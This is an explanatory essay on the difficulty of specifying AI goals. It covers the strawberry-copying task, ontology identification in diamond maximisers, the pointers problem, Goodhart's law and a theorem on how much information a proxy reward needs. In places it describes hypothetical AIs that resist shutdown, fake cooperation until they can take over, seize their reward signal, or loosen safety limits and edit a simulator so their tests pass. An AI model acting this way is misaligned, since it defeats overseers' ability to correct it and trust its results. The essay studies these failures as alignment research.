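Defenders of the example answer that the AI should not steer the large-scale state of the world. People could put materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and have the AI do the job there without any large effect outside. This explains the intention, but a formal specification would have to define "large" and "steer". Researchers' formal measures of side effects try to do something similar. The specification would also have to settle whether the new biotechnology counts as a side effect once people learn how it works.

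One critic would replace the whole task with a test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds. Anyone could check whether the robot had affected anything outside the house. The reply is that making coffee is too easy to test alignment, because people understand every step and could steer the robot by remote control. They could not steer an AI through inventing a technology they did not understand.

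Yudkowsky stressed that the task does not sound like a trolley problem or raise deep issues of human flourishing. Soares thinks it is harder to aim a very capable AI at anything than to decide where to aim it. People with opposing moral theories can agree on what it means to put two strawberries on a plate. However, "nothing else" still requires some value judgments, because if the work uses up a town's water or makes the laboratory a degree warmer, someone has to decide which of these changes matters.

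### Capability, direction and restraint

Soares reads the task as a test of three things at once. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes great capability. If the AI does this rather than something else, its makers have shown they can direct it. If it then stops, it is either *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down, or very well aligned with what Soares calls "a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction".

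Each of these is easy to achieve alone. A simple fruit-picking robot follows directions, and a rock meets the requirement to do nothing else. Soares wants to test them together because he expects an AI's skills to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows goals stated in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answers moral questions correctly. Then its general reasoning improves enough for it to master fields far from its training, and it starts to resist shutdown.

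Soares argues that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, but nothing comparable steers it towards the goals its makers want. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people still invented contraception. The strawberry task requires new biotechnology, so it pushes an AI into the range of ability where he expects ordinary training to fail.

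Commenters on Soares's essay questioned this forecast. One asked why an AI would not become good at science well before it pursued goals coherently enough to avoid shutdown, even if both depend on the same kind of thinking. The commenter compared this to mass and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing, though people who can harness enormous amounts of energy still cannot turn it into large piles of matter. If the same is true of intelligence, an AI might be able to copy strawberries while people could still easily direct and stop it.

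Capability is not a specification problem. Direction is partly one, because designers need a goal concept for matching strawberries before they can direct an AI towards it. The AI then has to adopt that goal and keep it, which is the problem of inner alignment and worries Soares more. Specification matters most for restraint, since "nothing else" covers the whole world outside the plate. Corrigibility might make this easier, because people who can stop an AI do not have to define inaction in advance. But another commenter, who would prefer an AI to learn its user's preferences directly, called corrigibility ill-defined even as an informal idea. If so, designers would have to define corrigibility too.

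### Whether a well-meaning AI would pass

An AI that cared about people might refuse to stop after making the strawberries. One critic points out that about 155,000 people die every day. To pass the test, an AI able to invent advanced biotechnology would have to do nothing while they died, and perhaps while other developers came closer to building a dangerous AI. On this view, a well-meaning AI could fail the test, and passing it may be harder than achieving the alignment that people need to survive.

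Yudkowsky made a related point about Asimov's First Law just before he brought up strawberries. The law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. He said a robot that followed it exactly would never obey an order, because there would always be some tiny chance that somebody came to harm in the meantime.

Soares would avoid the problem by giving the first very capable systems limited jobs that end the period of acute danger. Some more reliable process would then work out what to aim for in the long run. Such a job needs an AI that stops when it has finished. A kind laboratory technician can also make two strawberries and go home, knowing that people will die that night, though the technician could do far less to save them than the AI could. The critic is right that the task tests restraint rather than goodness, so it is better suited to people who want a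 tool than to people who want a benevolent AI free to act on its own judgment.

### Whether copying strawberries is an unnatural goal

No upbringing would produce a person who cared about duplicating a strawberry and almost nothing else, and some critics doubt that training could produce such an AI. They expect an AI to learn habits of thought that become active in situations like those where the habits earned reward. For example, the thinking that led an AI to breed one puppy would become active again and lead it to breed another, and the AI would want to survive to do so. On this account, stopping after one success is unnatural for an AI. It would be easier to make an AI that cares about dogs, since people who love dogs show that a mind can have that goal.

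Language models give critics another reason for doubt. Developers can instil a tendency more easily when they have many examples of it. They have practically no examples of people copying strawberries cell by cell, but plenty of people following instructions, doing research and trying not to disrupt things. So a developer might train a general assistant on those plentiful examples and then direct it to the strawberry task, with people supervising each step of the research. Such an assistant would have many aims besides strawberries. These critics do not even want a method for giving an AI an arbitrary goal, because someone could use it to make an AI obsessed with paperclips.

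Yudkowsky told Harris that someone who knew enough could build almost any kind of mind, even one whose only defect was thinking 51 was prime. Nobody knows nearly enough to try, so neither side can prove its case by building one. But a general assistant that put two matching strawberries on the plate and then stopped would complete the task, so the AI need not care only about strawberries.

### Whether the difficulty is mostly biological engineering

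A patient team might solve the task without a major conceptual breakthrough. In the half-joking plan that begins with preserving the plate, the team would next take genetically identical strawberry ovules, grow them into fruit without a parent plant, as researchers have done with tomatoes, and use light to control when cells divide. They would then debug the process until it produced the same fruit every time. The plan's author guesses that this would take a thousand people a hundred years, mostly to learn millions of small facts about strawberries. Another commenter objected that tiny differences during growth would become large ones, so the fruit would need internal controllers to correct them as they arose. The author agreed that the team would need very fine control, perhaps at a scale smaller than a single cell.

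Others would have people split the problem into parts, such as scanning a strawberry piece by piece, inferring its structure from the readings and printing a copy with microscopic machines. Narrow AI systems would design these components and test them separately, and none would have to plan more than a month ahead. No single AI would then need the goal of copying strawberries.

In a follow-up essay, Soares answers a similar proposal, which he attributes to an imagined version of the researcher Eric Drexler. He expects that such separate services would either be too weak to matter or include one generally intelligent enough to raise the whole alignment problem again. He does not show that this would happen with strawberries, where each component has a fairly clear test. The task also sets no deadline, so it requires an AI with superhuman inventive powers only if people want the strawberries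 sooner than a large team could produce them.

### Strawberries and diamonds

The follow-up also compares the strawberry task with turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Soares considers the diamond task simpler, because the AI needs no restraint and because "diamond" is a much simpler concept than "strawberry" or "identical at the level of cells". Nobody would want the result, but the task separates the problem of making a very capable AI pursue a chosen goal from the problem of restraining it. Soares thinks that people have basically no idea how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal, and that success would be an enormous advance.

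Soares is comparing how hard it is to give an AI each goal, not how hard each goal is to achieve. A critic thinks the strawberry task is easier because it takes place in a small space over a limited time, with the materials close at hand. The diamond maker would have to process many kinds of matter, defeat everyone defending their territory, and keep its machines supplied with energy, and it might run into physics that nobody understands, such as that of black holes. These obstacles make the diamond goal harder to achieve, but an AI that turned only one planet into diamond before it failed would still have had the goal that its makers chose.

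Soares is pessimistic about the diamond task even though "diamond" has an exact definition, at least for an AI that describes the world in terms of atoms. So a perfect definition of "strawberry" would leave much of the strawberry task unsolved, and failure at the task would not prove that the word is impossible to define. The argument that specification itself is hard depends more on "nothing else", which the diamond task does not include.

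## Defining a goal when the AI's description of the world may change

Nobody has managed to write a program that would make about as much diamond as physics allows, even though diamond, unlike "strawberry", has an exact definition. Yudkowsky (2015) set this problem in *Diamond maximizer* and let programmers assume any finite amount of computing power, so the program can be extremely slow.

The definition counts carbon atoms that are bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and each atom adds to the score for as long as it keeps its four bonds. Yudkowsky's first version required three bonds, until a reader named Malcolm Ocean questioned it. Carbon atoms in graphite have three bonds, so an AI built to that draft would have made graphite instead of diamond.

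Yudkowsky wanted to separate the difficulty of complicated human values from whatever difficulty remains when the goal is simple, such as making diamonds. In the comments, Christiano doubted that making diamonds was much easier than what people really care about.

The remaining problem concerns the AI's *ontology*, the basic kinds of thing in which it describes the world, such as atoms, fields or everyday objects. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two ways programmers could be stuck. They may not know what the universe, and therefore diamond, is ultimately made of. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find one inside the AI's model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treat both as the problem of locating a goal's ontology within a world model, which they call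 *ontology identification*.

### Looking for diamonds inside AIXI

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight and drops any that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

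Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the measure on which AIXI excels. The score of an agent $A$ is

$$\sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A),$$

where $M$ runs over the programs that could be the agent's environment, $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of the program in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that $A$ collects in that environment. Each program takes in the agent's actions and returns its next sensor reading, one part of which is a number called the reward. Adding up the rewards is easy, because every program puts them in the same place.

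In place of $R_M$, a diamond maximiser needs a function that takes a program and returns the amount of diamond in the world the program describes. Programmers know what a program's output means, because it has to match the webcam's readings, but they don't know how the program works inside. One accurate program might keep a list of atoms, while another might store a quantum state in some compressed code, and no general rule converts such contents into an amount of diamond. In an extreme case, the program simulates a universe where an advanced civilisation evolves and starts predicting the webcam's next reading. The function would then have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had kept a tally of the diamonds in our world.

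Designers could avoid looking inside by rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds, since pictures are part of what it observes. But AIXI would then take control of the camera, much as the strawberry system could hold a picture in front of its own webcam.

Soares considers letting people hand out the reward and punish any attempt to seize it. A capable enough agent would cooperate while they held the controls and look for a way to take over permanently. An agent that maximises reward pursues the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, and Soares thinks guaranteeing this is close to impossible.

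### An agent restricted to classical atoms

Programmers could instead make the hypotheses readable by allowing only one kind. In Arbital's example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclear physics let their agent consider only simulated universes made of classical atoms. Every universe is stored in the same format, which gives each atom's element as a number (6 for carbon) and lists the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Otherwise the agent works like AIXI and chooses the action that leads to the most expected diamond.

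The thought experiment makes the programmers' task easier by giving them a computer of any size that nothing in the universe can damage, and a rule for converting simulated light into webcam readings. It also lets them patch their model of physics until it reproduces everything they have ever observed.

The trouble starts when the agent obtains evidence about nuclei that the programmers never had. The agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms, and none of them explains this evidence directly. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is a classical universe containing an enormous computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that imaginary computer. Its actions are hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in the real universe.

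Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses does not help if the utility function cannot find carbon atoms in them. Suppose it returns some constant $c$ for every quantum universe, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent's universe is one of these. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$p\,c + \sum_{w} P(w)\,U(w,a),$$

where $w$ runs over the classical universes. If no action changes $p$, the first term is the same for every action and cannot affect the choice. So even if the agent is 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum, the remaining one chance in a million determines everything it does.

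Today's programmers know about quantum mechanics, so they would not make this particular mistake. But quantum field theory is less than a century old, and Soares observes that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries. He wants a design that does not assume present-day physics is correct.

A practical AI would probably run into the problem well before it discovered any new physics. It would eventually find a more efficient way to store its information about diamonds, and a function written to count 6s in lists would stop working because the information would no longer be in lists.

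### Carrying a goal over to a new description

A diamond collector who learns about nuclei still wants diamonds. She concludes that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls the task of getting an AI to make this adjustment *utility rebinding*, and says it has no formula, or even a candidate, that would produce the common-sense result.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an "ontological crisis", which happens when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. For example, designers might give an agent that uses classical physics the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model might not mention atoms at all. There has been one attempt to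 solve this problem for miniature worlds.

De Blanc's remedy is to translate between the models. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ the utility function on the states of $O_0$. With a map $\phi$ from the states of $O_1$ to those of $O_0$, the agent can give any new state $s$ the utility $U(\phi(s))$. The map may instead assign a new state probabilities over several old states, in which case the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

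To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, $\phi$ and a rough inverse $\phi^{-1}$, that let each model stand in for the other. Someone who wants to know what an action does in the new model should be able to translate the current state into the old model, predict the result there, translate it back, and get nearly the right answer. Let $T_i^x$ be the table of how action $x$ changes the state in model $i$, and $A_i$ the table of what the sensors show in each state. The best pair of maps minimises

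$$\sum_x \left[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\right] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's initial model of the corridor has four squares. It can observe only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, a simple search matched each end of the old model to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

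The method works well on the corridor because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square utility 1 and the middle square about one half, and it is not obvious that standing in the middle should count as half a success. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, it takes too much computation for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors never change.

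It also works best when the two models have nearly the same structure, and classical atoms and quantum fields have very different structures. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. One broad group involves changes in how finely a model divides the world, and the corridor seems to be an easy case of this.

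### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Rebinding can also raise questions that the old goal does not settle. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so it can form diamond, but it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky could include it by writing "any number of neutrons" only because he already knew about isotopes. The old concept of carbon does not require that answer, and a goal restricted to carbon-12 would fit everything the earlier programmers had meant.

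Learning more about the world can make the boundary of a concept unclear, as Arbital points out with the concept "person". People who know only human beings and rocks can easily tell persons from everything else. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same brain regions as humans, with a smaller frontal cortex, and can plan and feel empathy but lack the full grammar of human language. Knowing all the facts about chimpanzee brains would not settle the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. An AI that translated "person" into a description of brain regions would implicitly answer that question by where it drew the line.

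So rebinding is partly a moral decision, and a formula that handled diamonds perfectly might still get the moral part wrong. One suggestion is to separate the two parts by first working out how an AI should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and then having it detect unclear cases such as carbon-14 and refer them to people.

Some people who learn that everything is made of atoms feel that love or free will no longer has a place in the world. Arbital compares them to the agent that could not find carbon in a quantum universe. Their desires developed along with a picture of the world that contains whole people, and they can't connect those desires to a description of particles. Most people get over this, though nobody can write down how they do it.

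### The pointers problem

So far the goal and the model have belonged to the same agent. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth considers a case where a person has the goal and an AI has a different, better model. He calls the resulting difficulty the *pointers problem*.

He treats the person as an idealised agent that chooses actions to maximise expected utility according to its own model of the world. Most variables in that model are *latent*, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them. For example, the person infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches their eyes. Human values depend on these latent variables. Someone who wants a friend to be happy would not accept a convincing smile as a substitute.

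Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and merely believing it would not be enough. But the ghosts' happiness exists only in the person's model, so the AI has nothing in the world to improve. Wentworth compares talk of such values being "actually satisfied" to a type error, the programming mistake of giving a function the wrong kind of input.

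Learning values from people's judgements does not avoid this. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from many possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person notices the genocide, and ranks the world low, only if the pictures happen to include a news report about mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

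The AI could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but people cannot foresee everything an action leads to, and their model of the world leaves out some actions entirely, as a premodern thinker's left out genetic engineering. Observing people's behavior would also miss some of what they value. For example, a person may care about strangers whom her choices will never affect, so those choices cannot show how much she cares.

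The AI will therefore predict the world badly if it adopts the person's model, but if it keeps its own, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth does not think this problem is always insurmountable. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. The same is presumably true of "strawberry". Wentworth has since worked on a formal account of which concepts have this property, based on what he calls natural latents.

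If an AI's model contains a counterpart to a human concept, it is possible to point the AI to that concept, but we still need a way to do so. Some readers of Wentworth's essay thought it conflated the question of whether the AI's model contains anything like "tree" with the question of how to construct feedback that directs the AI to that concept once we know it is there. The webcam example in which a woman labels strawberries concerns only the second question, because a system that could predict her mistakes would surely have a concept of strawberries.

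### Proposed ways out

If AIXI's problem is that its hypotheses can be any program, designers might require hypotheses to be written in a language that people can read. Such a language could describe the world as objects that fall into categories and affect one another, and still be rich enough to account for any data a program could produce. Designers would hope that the simplest accurate hypothesis in this language already listed diamond among its categories, perhaps as number 803,844. A search program could identify that category by structure, looking for things that consist of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons and bond to four of their own kind, although requiring six neutrons would exclude carbon-14. The program could repeat the search whenever the model changed.

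This has the same drawback as restricting the agent to classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis in the chosen language may describe a machine that simulates something the language cannot express well, and the categories would then describe the machine instead of what it simulates.

A review published with *The Pointers Problem* proposes a stricter version. The designers write the reward $r$ in a fixed model that leaves much about the world unspecified, and the agent may consider a hypothesis only if it comes with a map $\iota$ from its own states to the states of that model. The reward for a state $s$ is then $r(\iota(s))$. De Blanc's agent has to look for a translation after its model changes, whereas this agent never considers a model without one. This removes the crisis, provided the true physics has such a map. The designers would have to write a model of atoms loose enough for quantum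 physics to map onto it but definite enough to define a diamond.

Another proposal defines diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But a picture, like the button press in the webcam example, results from a long chain of causes, and the AI might pick the wrong one. Several sets of labelled pictures might together identify the diamond as the right cause, and later researchers have worked out versions of this idea in detail.

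Christiano noticed that an AI clever enough to think about distant superintelligences might conclude that they run many simulations of AIs exactly like itself. It would then judge that its pictures most probably came from one of those simulations, so whoever ran them could influence what the AI took its goal to be.

An AI that is unsure how to apply its goal could also ask its programmers, but it has to identify them first, and its definition of "programmer" can fail in the same way as its definition of "diamond". If it defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it cannot identify anyone to ask. Designers could define the programmers' answer as whatever is typed on a particular keyboard, but this ties the goal to an observation again, and the AI could type the answer itself. The ability to ask is still worth building in because it would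 help with doubts about isotopes, but it cannot be the only safeguard against a change of ontology.

Turner, who rejects the demand for an ungameable objective, would not write the goal down at all. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how simple training methods might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. The AI need not maximise them, and the exercise even allows it to kill everyone, but it must want diamonds instead of something that merely accompanied them in training. A reply, *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, predicts that the AI would acquire other aims, such as glittering things, stones cut in certain styles or being close to diamonds. A defender of the plan agreed that this was a main way it could fail, but thought that fairly simple changes to the training would plausibly prevent it.

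### Taste and smell

Animals already solve a version of the problem. They reliably find the sugar and fat they need without any theory of chemistry, because their tongues and noses respond to the molecules themselves. People went on liking sugar after chemists worked out its structure. On this view, designers should start with a sensor for diamond that works like a tongue and let the AI learn its concept of diamond around that sensor. A picture of a diamond on a screen would not pass, because the sensor would need contact with the material itself.

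The argument depends on how hard each sense is to fool. Films and video games have replaced much of what people used to look at, while synthetic food has replaced far fewer of the real ingredients in their cooking. Digestion adds a further check, because an animal that has to eat a piece of fruit to get the reward cannot get it repeatedly from the same piece.

The critic admits that this argument does not carry over neatly to diamonds. A diamond lasts practically forever, so an AI could lick a single stone for as long as it liked, and an AI that consumed its diamonds would never build up a pile. The designers would need some further way to reward accumulation. The tongue can be fooled too. Saccharin, sold since the nineteenth century, tastes sweet but is not sugar. The critic answers that a sense only has to stay hard to fool until the creature relying on it has matured enough to have other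 reasons not to cheat. This may well describe how people come to refuse drugs they know they would enjoy. An agent like AIXI has no such reasons, so it would look from the start for something that registers as diamond but is not.

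## Why an approximate definition can fail under strong optimisation

A strawberry detector can be right about almost every object in a market and still make a bad goal for an AI. Suppose a detector gives photographs a score from 0 to 1. Real strawberries score about 0.95 and most other things score below 0.2, but one object in ten million, such as a pincushion with an unlucky pattern of dots, scores 0.999. These numbers are invented. Anyone who tries the detector on a few thousand random objects will almost certainly find no mistake. Now let a system look through $N$ random objects and pick the one with the highest score. It picks a freak object whenever its search includes one, which happens with probability

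$$1-(1-10^{-7})^N.$$

*Optimisation pressure* means how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score highly. The chance that a search includes at least one object that fools the detector is about 0.01% for a thousand objects, 63% for ten million, and over 99.99% for a hundred million. The detector is equally accurate in each case, but a wide enough search will almost certainly include an object that it wrongly gives the highest score. A system that can make its own objects can work out which pattern scores highest and print it.

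The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar effect in the 1970s, when statistical patterns that central banks used to steer the economy broke down once the banks relied on them. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law* comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished several ways this can happen, and the detector illustrates four of them. The top scorer among a hundred real strawberries probably owes part of its score to flattering light. Among the objects with the very highest scores, pincushions outnumber fruit. Red paint raises the score of a green strawberry without ripening it. And a trader who learns how the detector works can make fakes that pass it. Flattering light does little harm because the buyer still gets a strawberry, but the other three cases leave her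 with nothing to eat.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome occurs by some physically possible route. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The pump does not understand English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes futures more likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

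The pump has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from any future in which somebody presses it. The button doesn't help, because a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it.

If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. More patches are needed to cover the user's other values. The user wants her alive, but also unburned and not terrified, and would accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. Yudkowsky compares the growing list to a chess program that stores a move for every possible position, and concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

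People overlook these outcomes because they never consider plans they find appalling. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters tried this in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism, especially of young females. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

Some readers took the essay as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky rejected this reading and pointed out that the pump is not an AI. The essay is about how long a complete description of human values would have to be, and therefore how much designers have to get into an AI's goals. An AI could predict people's reactions to the explosion perfectly and still cause it.

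The story shows that distance is a bad proxy for rescue and that one or two patches do not fix it, but not that every wish requires specifying a whole morality. The pump searches everything that physics allows, and the essay sets aside genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", so the essay leaves open how much a designer has to specify for a given task and strength of search.

### How much information a safe reward needs

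*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this question mathematically, with a designer, an agent and an environment. The true reward $r^*(o)$, a number between −1 and 1, measures how much the designer likes outcome $o$. The agent receives only a proxy reward $\hat r$, which the designer might write in code or learn from people's choices. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The result therefore does not cover training that judges actions directly, such as training an AI to imitate people.

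The environment $\rho^*$ gives the probability of each outcome under each policy the agent could follow. The agent knows the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. An independence condition limits the designer's foresight:

$$\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*.$$

The proxy is related to the environment only through what the designer wants. Designers are in roughly this position when they must choose the reward before anyone knows what the agent will be able to do.

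Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best average true reward that a policy can earn without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best average true reward from an agent that knows the environment but maximises a reward function containing no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot, for instance, that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to do so, and little that people value would be likely to survive. The paper concentrates on cases where $\bar V$ and its accompanying standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ are close to zero and $V_0$ is well above them.

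The designer chooses a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "catastrophic". If the threshold were just below $V_0$, an agent that does slightly more harm than a robot lying on the floor would count as catastrophic.

Their example is closer to the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe". A power company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then edits the simulator so the new code still passes. The designers could forbid either trick once they knew about it, but, as with the Outcome Pump, they cannot list all the tricks in advance.

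Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what the agent is able to bring about reveals nothing about what the designer wants. If the agent's average true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_{o}p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\;\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

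The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. If the designer sends the agent a fixed-length message, such as a set of labelled choices, the message must contain at least that many bits, or the agent's average performance will fall below the threshold.

The second factor on the right compares two biased coins. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbf{d}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between coins with probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

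$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It is large when arbitrary outcomes are almost always worthless but the designer demands good ones. It typically grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

The first factor is the *expected attainability* $p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)$, the chance that a capable agent trying to produce exactly outcome $o$ would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in. If even the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a million, a designer who describes a single good outcome has almost certainly described one the agent cannot produce. The designer needs a contingency plan with about a million alternatives.

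The proof of a simple case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable, and the designer doesn't know which one when writing the proxy. The agent will take the highest-scoring outcome in the achievable group. So the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in most of the million groups, and each group adds to the information the proxy must contain.

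A small calculation with invented numbers, which are not from the paper, gives a sense of scale. Let $V^\dagger=0.5$, let $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.01$, and let the highest attainability be one in a million. The divergence is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33\text{ bits},$$

and multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits. That is 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical photograph from a phone. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 cuts the divergence to about 0.06 bits and the total to about 60,000.

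Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for an agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome there is the whole future sequence of requests, data and test logs, and describing one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need descriptions of millions or billions of outcomes, so the designer would have to supply millions or billions of terabytes.

Most of the difference comes from how rare safe outcomes are. By the paper's formula, the information needed to identify *some* safe outcome depends on the share of outcomes that are safe, however long each outcome is. If one sequence in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would identify a safe one. The terabyte figure makes sense only if safe sequences are so rare that identifying one takes almost as much information as writing it out. This may be true of random strings of data, nearly all of which are gibberish, but the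 paper offers the figure as a rough guess, not a measurement.

### What the theorem assumes

The assumption that each outcome's reward is independent fits strawberries poorly. If a strawberry on a plate is a good outcome, so is the same strawberry a centimetre to the left, and a designer who conveys that the first is good has also conveyed that the second is. Theorem 2 allows for this by dividing outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards between cells. The bound keeps its form, but attainability now means the chance that the agent can reach *any* outcome in the cell.

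This can lower the bound greatly. For example, a capable agent can almost always reach some outcome in the cell "an edible strawberry is on the plate and little else has changed", because if one shop has sold out, another probably has not. With attainability close to 1, the invented numbers above give a bound of about 2.33 bits instead of 2.3 million.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalising helps this much. They expect similar outcomes to be achievable in the same circumstances, so if one member of a cell can't be achieved, the others can't either. If that holds exactly and the environment is deterministic, a cell is no more attainable than its members and the factor stays in the millions. Their expectation seems right for sequences of events that differ in a few details, but not for the full range of ways to get a strawberry onto a plate, which involve different shops, routes and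 fruit.

However, Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent knows the division into cells. An agent that already groups outcomes as people do needs only a few more bits to learn which group they want. The information about strawberries still needs a source, possibly a trained language model.

People also shape their surroundings to suit themselves, which weakens the assumption that achievable outcomes reveal nothing about what people want. Shops sell strawberries because people like to eat them, so an agent could learn something about its designers from what is easy to buy. This evidence is weaker for outcomes that only a superhuman agent could produce, because people have had no reason to arrange or prevent them.

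The most important assumption may be that the reward stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues say that specifying a reward only once is clearly not the best approach. Designers could correct the agent while watching it work, or the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. The question of when such updating would avoid catastrophe is left for later research. Updating would fail if the agent prevented the correction, as the falling beam does in Yudkowsky's story, so it works only if the agent is corrigible.

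Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines a less formal version of the argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two ways of valuing outcomes may agree in ordinary cases, but an extreme search goes far beyond those cases. If the agreement breaks down there, the outcome with the best proxy score should be about as good as a random one. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. Theorem 1 settles this by assuming that rewards are independent, so agreement about one outcome implies nothing about another.

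Carlsmith tests the argument on people, whose values also differ. Some of his friends would be content with a future of blissful experiences inside machines, which Yudkowsky regards as a loss of nearly everything worthwhile. If any small difference in values were fatal under extreme optimisation, most people, given enough power, would be as dangerous to one another as an AI that wanted only paperclips. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do far better than that. If he is right, some imperfect approximations do not fail under strong optimisation, and the question is which kinds of error they can contain.

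### Tests that stop measuring the task

Software tests look like a much more reliable proxy than a strawberry detector, because developers can run a program and see whether it passes. Recent models have shown how this proxy fails too.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

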